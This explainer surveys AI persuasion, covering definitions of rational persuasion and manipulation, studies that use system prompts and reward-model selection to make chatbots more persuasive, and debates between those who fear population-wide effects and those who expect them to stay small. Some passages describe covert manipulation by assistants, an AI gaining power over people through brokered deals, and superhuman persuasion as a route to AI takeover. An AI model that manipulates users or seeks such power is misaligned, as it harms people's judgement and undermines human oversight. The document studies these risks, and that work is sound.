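# AI persuasion: how much it could change what people believe, why powerful actors would want it, and what could limit it

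## What AI persuasion is and what the dispute is about

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Political parties, advertisers, charities and governments have long paid people to do this work, and chatbots can now do some of it. Experiments have shown that when a person types an opinion and a chatbot replies with arguments, the person's opinion often moves a little within ten minutes. People still disagree about how much this matters outside experiments, and about what those who control such a tool would do with it.

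In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes" (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). Whether this has come true depends on what counts as persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers at changing minds in typed conversations. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts a much wider range of skills, including building relationships and capturing attention, and guesses that current systems fall between the median person and the median professional. Linch's examples of the human peak are Henry Kissinger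 in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk. Both assessments could be right, because a typed exchange with a stranger tests little of what either man was good at.

### Fair means and unfair ones

Most research on AI uses the word "persuasion" broadly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any attempt to shape a belief or action that the person could in principle resist, which excludes force and threats. This includes both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. But *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026)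 uses "persuasion" only for the fair kind.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a coming local vote on a sugar tax, and the chatbot's operator wants her to vote yes. Any reply meant to get her to vote yes is persuasion, whatever methods it uses. It is rational persuasion if the chatbot tells her that it is arguing for the tax, describes what happened to soft-drink sales in a city that introduced one, and links to the study. She can read the study and decide that it doesn't convince her. It is manipulation if the chatbot uses a record of her father's diabetes from an earlier chat to tell her that a daughter who cared would vote yes, and falsely adds that the polls close in an hour.

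Suppose the chatbot gives her eight true findings in favour of the tax and leaves out the three that count against it. She has received relevant facts, which fits the definition of rational persuasion, but she also has a wrong idea of the evidence as a whole, which looks a lot like misrepresentation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between the two.

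The woman cannot see what is missing, because the other side is absent from a private chat. This weakens the defence that barristers and campaigners do the same thing every day and that the other side is free to answer. The problem is worse when there are many points to check. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes AI agents that could draw on an enormous stock of information and cherry-pick points faster than anyone could check them. Experiments on AI persuasion also largely test this kind of one-sided argument. Researchers tell a model which side to take, and the instruction that works best is to fill the replies with facts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

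### How a model comes to argue for something

A language model is a program trained on hundreds of billions of words of text to predict how people use language. Developers then shape how it answers through further training, called post-training. Some of the original text was written to persuade, so, as Jones and Bergen point out, a model can pick up persuasive language without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, therefore define AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it.

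An operator, the company or person who runs a model for others, can deliberately direct it to persuade people, most easily by giving it instructions. Operators put these in a system prompt, text that comes before every conversation and is usually hidden from the user, and the model follows them. The simplest instruction that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* was "Be as persuasive as you can". Instructions can also set a hidden aim. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal this way, and told it to use manipulative techniques in one condition but not in another.

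Post-training takes more work. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods in their 2025 experiments. The first was to train models further on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, so that they would imitate them. The second used about 56,000 more conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will move a person's belief. At each turn the chatbot generated at least twelve replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. Imitation made no measurable difference, but selection by the reward model increased persuasion and brought a small model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, up to about the level of a much larger commercial one.

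Anyone with access to a model can write an instruction, but building a reward model requires a large record of conversations, together with the opinions people held before and after them. A company with millions of users is far better placed to collect that than a local party branch. Once somebody has built the reward model, though, using it doesn't require a data centre.

In all these cases, a person or institution decides what the AI tries to persuade people of. An AI system that persuades people to further its own goals is a separate question, which Jones and Bergen classify as misalignment rather than misuse.

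### Where people meet it

People who argue about AI persuasion often have different situations in mind.

The form of AI persuasion that researchers know best is a conversation in which a chatbot argues openly. The chatbot takes a side on immigration or asks for a donation, and the person can object and get a reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that a few campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots this way to canvass voters by text message. Such a conversation can cover an issue in depth, but only if the voter agrees to take part.

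Feeds and advertisements need no such agreement. AI writes the posts and adverts, or decides which ones each person sees. Burtell and Woodside therefore count recommender systems, the algorithms that order videos and posts, as persuasive AI. A large audience is easy to buy this way, but each item gets a few seconds of attention and cannot respond to what the reader thinks of it.

Persuasion can also come within the help that people ask for from everyday assistants, which they consult about recipes, symptoms, job applications and occasionally politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) opens with this episode and notes that attempts can be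 less blatant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, researchers told a shopping assistant to promote sponsored products, and most participants chose one, largely without noticing the promotion.

Altman's worry has moved towards this last channel. In an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he imagined the whole world talking to one model that "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

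### How studies measure a change of mind

Researchers could measure an attitude shift by asking 2,000 volunteers to rate the statement "The government should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They would then randomly assign half the volunteers to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for the statement, and the other half, the control group, to chat with a bot about gardening. Afterward, everyone would rate the statement again. If both halves started at an average of 45, and the first half ended at 57 and the control group at 47, the attitude shift would be 57 minus 47, or 10 points.

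The chatbot's effect is 10 points, the difference between the first group's movement of 12 points and the control group's movement of 2. The control group moved without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it. The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that leaned to one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. That is a harder test than a comparison with people who chatted about gardening.

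Ten points is close to the average shift that large studies find after a single conversation. Simon compares this to someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. The same average could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move at all.

Units cause confusion too. Studies with different scales often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on their five-point scale. The same conversation changed the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The last number sounds much bigger because it counts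 votes, and a modest shift in opinion changes many votes if many people were close to switching. Some papers also use "percentage points" to mean points on a 0 to 100 scale, which don't refer to a share of people.

The effect on a population also depends on how many people have the conversation. It is roughly the average shift among those who have it, multiplied by their share of the population. If a conversation moves people by 10 points and one adult in fifty has it, average opinion in the country moves by 0.2 points, and by less if the effect fades or the other side runs its own chatbot. The share can be low even when someone works hard to raise it. Velez and colleagues gave people an assistant secretly instructed to bring up basic income whenever the conversation allowed, and after eight weeks the subject had never come up for two in five of them.

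The same multiplication can also give a large result. If most adults came to rely on one or two assistants that leaned the same way on many subjects, the share would be close to one, and even a small lean would add up. People who change their minds also talk to their friends, which can spread the effect. A shift that no single voter would notice can decide a close election.

### The temptation claim

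A powerful actor, in this debate, is a government, AI company, wealthy individual, party or movement that could put persuasive AI in front of many people. One would expect the cynical ones to be interested. The temptation claim concerns the sincere ones, who believe that the world would be better if more people held their values. As a chain of premises it runs:

1. The tool works: it changes enough minds, by enough, to be worth using.
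2. It is cheap compared with other ways of changing minds.
3. The actor thinks that its own values are good, and that their spread would do good.
4. Little stops it, whether law, company rules, technical barriers or public anger.

So the actor has a strong reason, by its own standards, to use the tool, and using it will feel more like a duty than a vice.

Most of the dispute is about the first premise, and "works" means different things for different aims. A government that wants to change a nation's religion needs persuasion to work across the population, while a company that wants to win over thirty legislators only needs it to work on individuals.

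Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a saving, but not a dramatic one. Burtell and Woodside considered prohibition, labels for AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies as ways to limit AI persuasion, and concluded that none would be completely effective. Imperfect measures can still deter, so the fourth premise needs more support than this conclusion provides.

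The third premise does not require bad character, and it is true of most people. In the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, mentions persuading people to eat better as a good use of such influence. Few would object to that example, but anyone equally sure of another goal could use the same reasoning. The argument still has a gap, because an actor's values may include respect for other people's judgement, which would give a sincere actor a reason to hold back, at least from manipulation.

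Four views organise the debate:

- Persuasive AI could change what whole populations believe.
- The effect on populations will stay small, because attention is scarce and settled views are hard to move.
- People who are sure of their own values will be tempted to use it, which is the temptation claim.
- AI should be used to persuade people of things that are true and useful.

Anyone who holds the last of these views has to account for a finding in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) that the same models can raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on their instructions. The four views don't exclude one another. Someone can expect the effects to stay small and still expect powerful actors to try AI persuasion, because those actors are tempted by what they believe it can do.

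## The view that persuasive AI could change what whole populations believe

People worried about AI persuasion well before chatbots were good enough to test. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, imagined systems that would let anyone enter a conclusion and a target audience and get back the arguments most likely to convince that audience. Dai thought people would then put their own values at risk every time they joined a discussion.

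Dai also expected that training an AI to manipulate people would be easier than training one to protect them. A trainer can check whether manipulation worked by seeing whether the target now accepts the new values or does what the trainer wanted. There is no such check for protection, because nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Since October 2020, Dai's list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* has included the possibility that persuasion tools cause "a massive deterioration of collective epistemology", meaning that society gets much worse at working out what is true.

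### Time as the scarce input

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gave the fullest early version of the case. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She began by conceding that canvassing and propaganda seem to have small effects where anyone has measured them, and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. If a short message could change people's politics, more people should have switched.

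Barnes thought that campaigns might lack the time needed to change people's views. A campaign gets a few minutes with each voter, while friends and partners get thousands of hours. She guessed that friends and partners influence people's views much more, though she admitted that good data are hard to find. No party or company could afford to hire a close friend for every voter. AI companions, assistants, tutors and therapists would remove that limit, because they can talk to each user for as long as the user likes. AI could then have a large effect on opinion even if it never became more persuasive per minute than a person.

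To make this concrete, she described systems that would each have to work about half the time:

- **A companion bot.** After some months the user has an emotional bond with it, and it affects the user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Whoever controls the bot chooses the opinions.
- **An assistant bot.** It is reliably right about things that the user can check in daily life, so the user comes to trust it on things that they can't check, and lets it summarise the news.
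- **"Highly competent persuasion".** The user knows from the start that the AI may be lying and can fake its evidence. They talk to it for as long as they want, and for the next few days they trust it above other sources.

An effect that lasts only a few days can still matter if the user comes back to the AI before it wears off, and by then the AI is the source they would choose.

The other half of the argument is that persuasion is easy to train for. A developer only has to measure people's opinions before and after a conversation, as experimenters do. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy five million hours of people's time at $20 an hour, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a model to explain things correctly is much harder, because an expert has to check each explanation. Dai, commenting on her report, thought this difference in difficulty was greatest in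 philosophy, where anyone can say whether an argument convinced them but nobody has a good account of what makes it correct. Even a company that doesn't want to persuade anyone could end up with a model that tells people what they want to hear, if it trains the model on customers' ratings.

Later evidence supports this part of the argument. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built in 2025 needed less than a five-hundredth of the conversations that Barnes had allowed for. But it predicted the opinions people gave straight after talking. Barnes had pointed out that these are a poor training signal, since people don't always believe what they say they believe, and a view can fade within weeks. Data on lasting change take longer to collect.

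### How better persuasion favours some ideologies

Barnes then considered how such tools would affect competition between religions and political movements. Those that urge their members to recruit others and raise their children as believers already tend to grow. Their growth is limited because true ideas have some advantage over false ones, and because beliefs are passed on unreliably. Children leave the faith, and converts drift from the doctrine or mix in beliefs from elsewhere. If AI made persuasion much more effective, more children would stay, converts would keep the doctrine intact, and its truth would matter less. Over time, the ideologies that most strongly urge their members to spread them would hold a larger share of the population.

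Fear would speed this up, because parents who think that a rival group's AI could convert their child have a reason to allow only AIs that share their own views. Barnes saw signs that many parents would want this. In 2016, about 40% of Americans said they would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party, and in Britain about a quarter said they would be unhappy. An AI tutor that parents can customise would give them far more control than choosing between local schools does.

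In a democracy, this could leave groups so isolated from one another that they can no longer cooperate or learn from each other's criticism. Where one government controls the AIs, it could lead to stable authoritarian rule. Both outcomes are forms of lock-in, in which a set of values or beliefs becomes very hard to revise. Barnes expected society to make worse decisions along the way, citing Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that the Soviet state imposed on its biologists. She also suspected there was a point of no return, after which those who control persuasive systems could take control of any scheme for certifying which AIs are truthful.

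Fear of AI persuasion could cause some of the isolation even if AI persuasion turned out to be weak, so this step depends less on the technology than the rest of the argument does. Parents who wrongly believe that a chatbot can brainwash their child will still keep the child away from it.

### Why small gains might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher now best known for the forecast AI 2027, had made a more modest case in 2020. He listed six kinds of persuasion tool:

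- **Analysers** study data about an audience and use it to shape messages, as campaigns already do with focus groups.
- **Feeders** select what people see, as search engines and recommendation algorithms do.
- **Chatbots** talk to the target directly.
- **Coaches** read the conversation so far and tell a human persuader what to say next.
- **Drugs** make the target more suggestible, perhaps in combination with a coach.
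- **The "Imperius Curse"**, which Kokotajlo named after a spell in the Harry Potter books, is an input that makes its target agree to almost anything. He expected it to work on AI systems and presumably not on people, because an attacker can copy an AI and try inputs on it until one succeeds.

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and the overall shift to be fairly small. He did not expect AI to drive the world mad, but he thought a small shift could matter a great deal. It would be "a big deal", he thought, if an analyser made a group's messages spread 10% better or a coach made a request 30% more likely to succeed.

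One reason to take the 10% seriously is that it could compound. If a message gains 10% more new readers each time people pass it on, by the twentieth round it reaches nearly seven times as many new readers as it otherwise would. This holds only while there are new people to reach and rivals lack the same tool, so a small advantage could grow this way but won't necessarily.

Kokotajlo feared that public reasoning would get somewhat worse just when societies faced hard collective decisions, including decisions about AI. He also thought this would raise the risk of war, revolution and sectarian violence. He expected larger ideologies to absorb smaller ones because they would have more money and data, and therefore better tools. A reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would also damage debate. Kokotajlo accepted the point and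 said he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number.

He made a similar point in a comment on Barnes's report, which he thought concentrated too much on exotic possibilities such as AI companions. He described a simpler scenario in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. If an hour a week of partisan content moved people two percentile points along the political spectrum in 2020, the same hour would now move them four. The figures were illustrative, and he asked for research that would track the real ones over time.

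### Persuasion by making good offers

All of this assumes that AI can get people to accept things they might be better off rejecting. Sceptics reply that people are good at resisting manipulation, and Barnes herself thought that evolution had probably left few easy ways for a stranger to manipulate anyone. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that AI could be very persuasive even if this is true. The easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. An AI that only did this could still be far more persuasive than any human, if it were far better at finding such actions. Honest persuasion therefore sets a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be.

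Two people can make only a limited number of deals with each other, but a financial market maker profits by acting as an intermediary between many people. It buys shares from those who want to sell now and sells them later to those who want to buy. Binder thinks the most powerful persuaders work in the same way, and gives Lyndon Johnson's career in the US Senate as an example.

When Johnson became Democratic leader, the post carried almost no formal authority, and its two previous holders had both lost their seats. Senators received committee places largely by seniority, so they often ended up on committees they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap. He also learned who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass, and who only needed to be seen voting for it. Senators got things they valued, and Johnson gained influence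 over them because everyone knew the next favour would come from him, even though many of them disliked and distrusted him throughout.

An AI could do this with millions of people. Each useful deal would bring it more users and more information about what people want, which would help it find the next deal. The danger is collective because each person gains from their own deal, even though they might all prefer that nobody, human or AI, gained so much power. Someone who refuses gives up all the benefits of their deal and barely slows the process. Competing AIs might limit each other's power by making better offers, but Binder doubts that the competition would stay even, since an early lead in knowledge and money would help produce a bigger one.

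A senator who accepted a better committee seat did not have to change his mind about anything, so Binder's argument shows how an AI, or the company that runs it, could gain power over what people do without changing what they believe. Johnson could arrange the swaps because he held the leadership, and an AI would need comparable access to people's affairs and some authority to settle deals for them. The argument only indirectly supports the idea that AI could change what populations believe. Someone who gained power this way could then use it to decide what schools teach or what the news covers.

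### The case at the end of 2026

The most recent statement of the worry comes from Linch Zhang, who works at the research organisation Forethought and publishes as Linch. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues as follows:

1. AI is already within the human range at persuasion.
2. It could go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and likeliest ways in which AI systems could take power from people.
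4. It could be catastrophic even if no AI takes over.
5. Society should therefore do much more to reduce and counter it.

The fourth point concerns what populations believe. Persuasive AI could leave people with false beliefs while they make decisions about much more powerful AI. It could also entrench preferences that people would not have reached by thinking carefully, and so make the long-term future worse.

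How demanding the second point is depends on what "superhuman" means. Linch ranks persuaders in tiers, from the median person, to the median professional at their own job, to the human peak, and calls an AI superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the peak in several important ways. Linch's examples of that peak are people who built or led something: Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, Sam Altman in corporate politics, and Muhammad in founding a religious movement. Linch does not assume that any sequence of words can take control of a mind, but the standard is still high, and current AI meets it only in short typed conversations, if at all. On persuasion more broadly, Linch points out that professional persuaders have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. Software engineers adopted it much faster, and persuaders would probably have done the same if AI were already as good as a professional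 at much of their work.

The jump from today's AI to persuasion well past the human peak is still a forecast. In a note at the top of the article, Linch says he wrote most of it before METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, and he leans towards a pause in AI development as the higher priority. If full automation does come first, societies would face very persuasive AI at the same time as many other drastic changes, with little time to learn to cope with it beforehand.

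### The authors' own odds, and how their forecasts have done

None of these writers thought the outcome they described was the most likely one. Barnes guessed that persuasion, as a problem separate from AI alignment, was perhaps a tenth as large as the standard worry about alignment failure, in which AI systems seek power for goals their developers never intended. She added that the two overlap, and that about a quarter of alignment catastrophes might include persuasion across a whole society. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools matter more than alignment.

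Barnes also estimated the chance that someone could build each system she had described, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI can make long-term strategic plans. She gave 30% for the companion bot, 30% for the assistant bot and 15% for highly competent persuasion, but called the numbers "very made-up". She thought that once AI could make such plans, AI systems that seek power would be the bigger concern.

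Forecasts of AI's capabilities have held up well. Barnes expected that within five to ten years people would struggle to tell a chatbot from a human unless they deliberately probed it, and Simon now mentions research on AI passing as human in long conversations as routine news. Kokotajlo thought that strong persuasion could come before AI matched humans in general ability. The 2026 experiments against champion debaters and canvassers fit that forecast, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, called their result definitive. The human experts matched the AI only when the researchers put artificial limits on it.

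Forecasts of AI persuasion's effects on society have done badly so far. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, found its predictions "frighteningly accurate". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of Kokotajlo's few clear misses was predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda. He later wrote that he had become a bit less concerned about AI propaganda and persuasion. In November 2026 Tadepalli looked for evidence that AI persuasion was working outside experiments and concluded that there was none.

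We would expect this if ability was never the main obstacle, but also if the effects were just delayed. Barnes thought companions and assistants would take several years to spread and have an effect, and the longer of her two sets of scenarios runs to 2031.

### From persuaded individuals to a changed society

The weakest step in the case is from influence over individuals to lasting change in a society. It starts by comparing an AI companion to a spouse. Married people often agree about politics, but partly because they chose each other, so their agreement overstates how much either has persuaded the other. A spouse also shares a home, money and perhaps children, and has to live with the results of any advice. Hours of conversation may have less influence without these. The closest test is the eight-week basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, which found little effect on political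 views. That result counts against the assistant bot scenario, though not decisively, because eight weeks with a new assistant builds much less trust than Barnes had in mind. No experiment has tested anything close to a companion that someone has confided in for years.

The effect on a whole population also depends on whether AI systems push people in the same direction. If half the population has an assistant that leans left and the other half has one that leans right, average opinion may not move. Kokotajlo granted that equally good tools on all sides might leave the balance between ideologies unchanged, but expected some groups to have much better tools than others. Barnes's isolated groups don't require such an imbalance, because society divides further if every group gets better at keeping its members. Stable authoritarian rule requires one controller to dominate, but a government in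 that position already has schools, censors and police. In Barnes's middle scenario for 2031, AI tutors are not much better at indoctrination than the teachers they replace.

Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess to belong to a group. The second kind is probably easier to change and matters less. In her optimistic scenario, people under authoritarian governments repeat the official line in public but privately believe what they did before.

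A ruler may not need more than that. Linch's definition of persuasion includes any attempt to change what people think *others* believe or will do, such as convincing each general that all the other generals support a coup. If this works, the claim becomes true without any general changing his politics. This may be the most plausible way for influence over a few people to change a whole society, because it doesn't require years of companionship or a shift in average opinion. The change may not last, though, because beliefs about what other people will do can reverse as fast as they formed once enough people see that the others never agreed.

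## The view that the effect on populations will stay small

Most sceptics accept that a chatbot in an experiment can change what people say they think, but they doubt that the effect across a whole country would be large. Their reasons come mainly from research on evolution, advertising and election campaigns, much of it older than chatbots. Most of these reasons would apply to any new tool of persuasion.

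### Why people are hard to fool

The most general argument comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that communication lasts in any species only if both senders and receivers benefit from it on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, those who ignored what they heard would have left more descendants, and eventually nobody would have listened. Yet people now depend on what others tell them for almost everything. Listening must therefore have benefited our ancestors, which was possible only if they were fairly good at telling useful information from harmful.

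Mercier gave two examples in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the jump reliably shows the dogs that they would probably lose the chase. A foetus has no honest way to show its mother how much food it needs. The mother and foetus both release large amounts of hormones, and the foetus ends up with about as much food as it would have had anyway.

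Mercier thinks humans started out suspicious and slowly became more open because they got better at checking what they were told. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, and our ancestors were probably more like them. If that is right, people who can't check what they hear should tend to ignore it. Mercier and his interviewer cite research in which tired or distracted people changed their minds less. They also cite the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners while making them read Mao, and converted almost none of them.

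Mercier calls these checks "open vigilance". People first compare a claim with what they already know. If it doesn't fit, they may still accept it because they hear a good argument or trust the source. Their trust depends on whether the source is likely to know and whether it has a reason to mislead them. When people estimate something like the length of the Nile and then hear another person's guess, they move about a third of the way towards it. If the two can talk, the one who knows more has more influence.

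An advert does badly on all of this because it comes from a stranger with something to gain and leaves no time for argument. A chatbot has plenty of time, and Mercier accepts that this matters. He thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more readers if he could talk to each of them. The experiments on AI persuasion therefore fit Mercier's theory quite well, since people in them hear arguments and change their minds somewhat. Mercier's checks protect people well against a stranger's bare assertion, but much less well against a source that is usually right and selects which true facts to mention.

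The evolutionary step also proves less than it may seem to, because listening only has to benefit people on average. Someone could be wrong about one important thing in ten and still do much better than someone who believed nobody. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Harkness (2020) notes in another review that Mercier himself says we evolved our sense of whom to trust among people we knew face to face and over a long time.

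He answers that the mismatch with modern life is real but mild. He compares it to food, arguing that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%, despite being surrounded by cheap calories. But someone who eats 10% too much every day for years gains a lot of weight, and the effect of a small daily bias in an assistant's answers could accumulate in the same way.

### Attention, settled views and action

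Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. A changed view also has to lead to action before it affects anything else.

Persuasion requires people's attention, and the internet already has more articles on every subject than anyone will read. In Mercier's example, commissioning an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, and getting more than a few hundred people on Facebook to read it costs much more. AI removes only the first expense. Tadepalli, who thinks the 2026 midterms support this argument, points out that participants in experiments volunteer their attention, while canvassers have to get people's attention before they close the door. People who sign up to discuss an issue may also hold their views on it less firmly than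 others.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this reasoning to the fear that AI would flood the internet with falsehoods. They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Falsehoods are already free and plentiful, yet most people see few of them, and a small, very active group reads most of them. Because reliable news has a much larger audience, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content before misinformation had the larger audience. This argument answers the fear of fake news well, but it applies less to a chatbot that argues from accurate facts. The researchers also set aside chatbots that form relationships with people as "entirely speculative".

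**Settled views.** People usually shift their views towards new information, but only a little, and their political loyalties often form early in life. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more but Democrats believe them less, which suggests that repetition can backfire when people distrust the source.

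Changing what people believe may not change what they do. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs, but according to Simon and Altay they hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Anti-smoking campaigns reduce smoking much less than raising the price of cigarettes does. Mercier partly explains this with a distinction, much like Barnes's, between beliefs that people act on and beliefs that they hold, even with great confidence, without acting on them. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents is afraid and keeps quiet, but people who say that an all-powerful CIA organised the September 11 attacks say so in public without fear of it. Voting is a partial exception, because people can vote on a belief at almost no risk to themselves, even if they would never risk money or safety on it.

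Together, these obstacles limit what better arguments can achieve. Suppose a campaign tries to contact 1,000 people, one in ten agrees to talk, one in ten of those changes their mind, and half of those act on it. The campaign gains five people. If it convinced everyone who agreed to talk, it would gain 50. To gain any of the other 950, AI would also have to get better at starting conversations or at getting people to act.

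### What campaigns achieved before AI

Well-funded, professionally staffed American election campaigns have tested persuasion on a large scale. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined the results of 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and adverts. When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average effect on their choice of candidate was effectively zero. The best guess was that contact persuaded one voter in 800, and the highest estimate the studies could support was one in 175.

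Few of the existing studies had measured face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door. The organisation first recruited voters for online surveys on many subjects, so that they would not connect the surveys with the visit. Canvassers then delivered either a pitch for a candidate or a placebo message, chosen at random, and later surveys compared the two groups. The average effect was again zero.

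In late August 2016, canvassing visits raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the effect had disappeared by the time the same voters answered another survey close to the election. In an earlier experiment, television adverts for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support by about five points but lost their effect within a week.

The same canvassers did much better in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so voters can't follow the party label. Campaigns on ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy directly, also had clear effects. Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a general election, most people choose by party label and voters have already heard all they care to know. In a later paper,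 *Voters Can Be Persuaded to Switch Candidate Support With New Info*, they tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election and found that information was more persuasive when it was about candidates voters knew less about.

A vote for president or senator is therefore among the hardest things to change. The average effect of zero is much weaker evidence about a new subject that people have heard little about and on which the parties have no clear position, such as how to regulate a technology that hardly existed five years ago.

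Good targeting may be another exception. Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on them. According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017), in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. They warn in their article that such results could be flukes, and that only campaigns with considerable resources can use the method. Cheap automated conversations could make it available to many more campaigns.

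Months of repeated adverts also had little effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of adverts against Trump in 2020. People in the treatment group saw an average of 754 adverts. The programme had no detectable effect on overall turnout, though turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The experiment measured only whether people voted, so it can't show how many switched sides.

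### When rivals have the same tool

Opposing campaigns undoing each other's work can't explain the zero effect that Kalla and Broockman found. When an experiment randomly chooses which voters receive a message, the opposing campaign doesn't know who they are, so it can't respond to them alone. Each contact is therefore weak on its own, and rivalry between campaigns is a further reason to expect small effects.

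Suppose a million voters are evenly divided between candidates A and B. Each campaign has a chatbot that talks once to some of the other candidate's supporters, and both chatbots win over the same share of the people they reach. The first row below uses Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact, and the other two use invented rates for a more persuasive AI.

| Share of people won over | Both reach 100,000 | A reaches 300,000 and B reaches 100,000 |
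|---|---|---|
| 1 in 800 | 500,000 to 500,000 | 500,250 to 499,750 |
| 1 in 50 | 500,000 to 500,000 | 504,000 to 496,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 500,000 to 500,000 | 520,000 to 480,000 |

If both sides reach the same number of people, the election is a tie however persuasive the chatbots are. In the bottom row, 20,000 people change their vote, 10,000 in each direction, so the totals do not change. When A reaches three times as many people, it gains three votes for each one it loses, and its lead grows as the chatbots become more persuasive. A wins by 500 votes at the old rate and by 40,000 if the chatbots win over one person in ten. Making better persuasion available to everyone therefore helps whichever side already has the larger audience.

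Research on television adverts is consistent with this view. HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* reports an estimate by the political scientist Christopher Warshaw and colleagues that a campaign gains about 0.2 percentage points of the vote for every 1,000 more adverts it runs than its opponent. Adverts that the opponent matches add nothing. The effect was much greater in less prominent races than in presidential ones.

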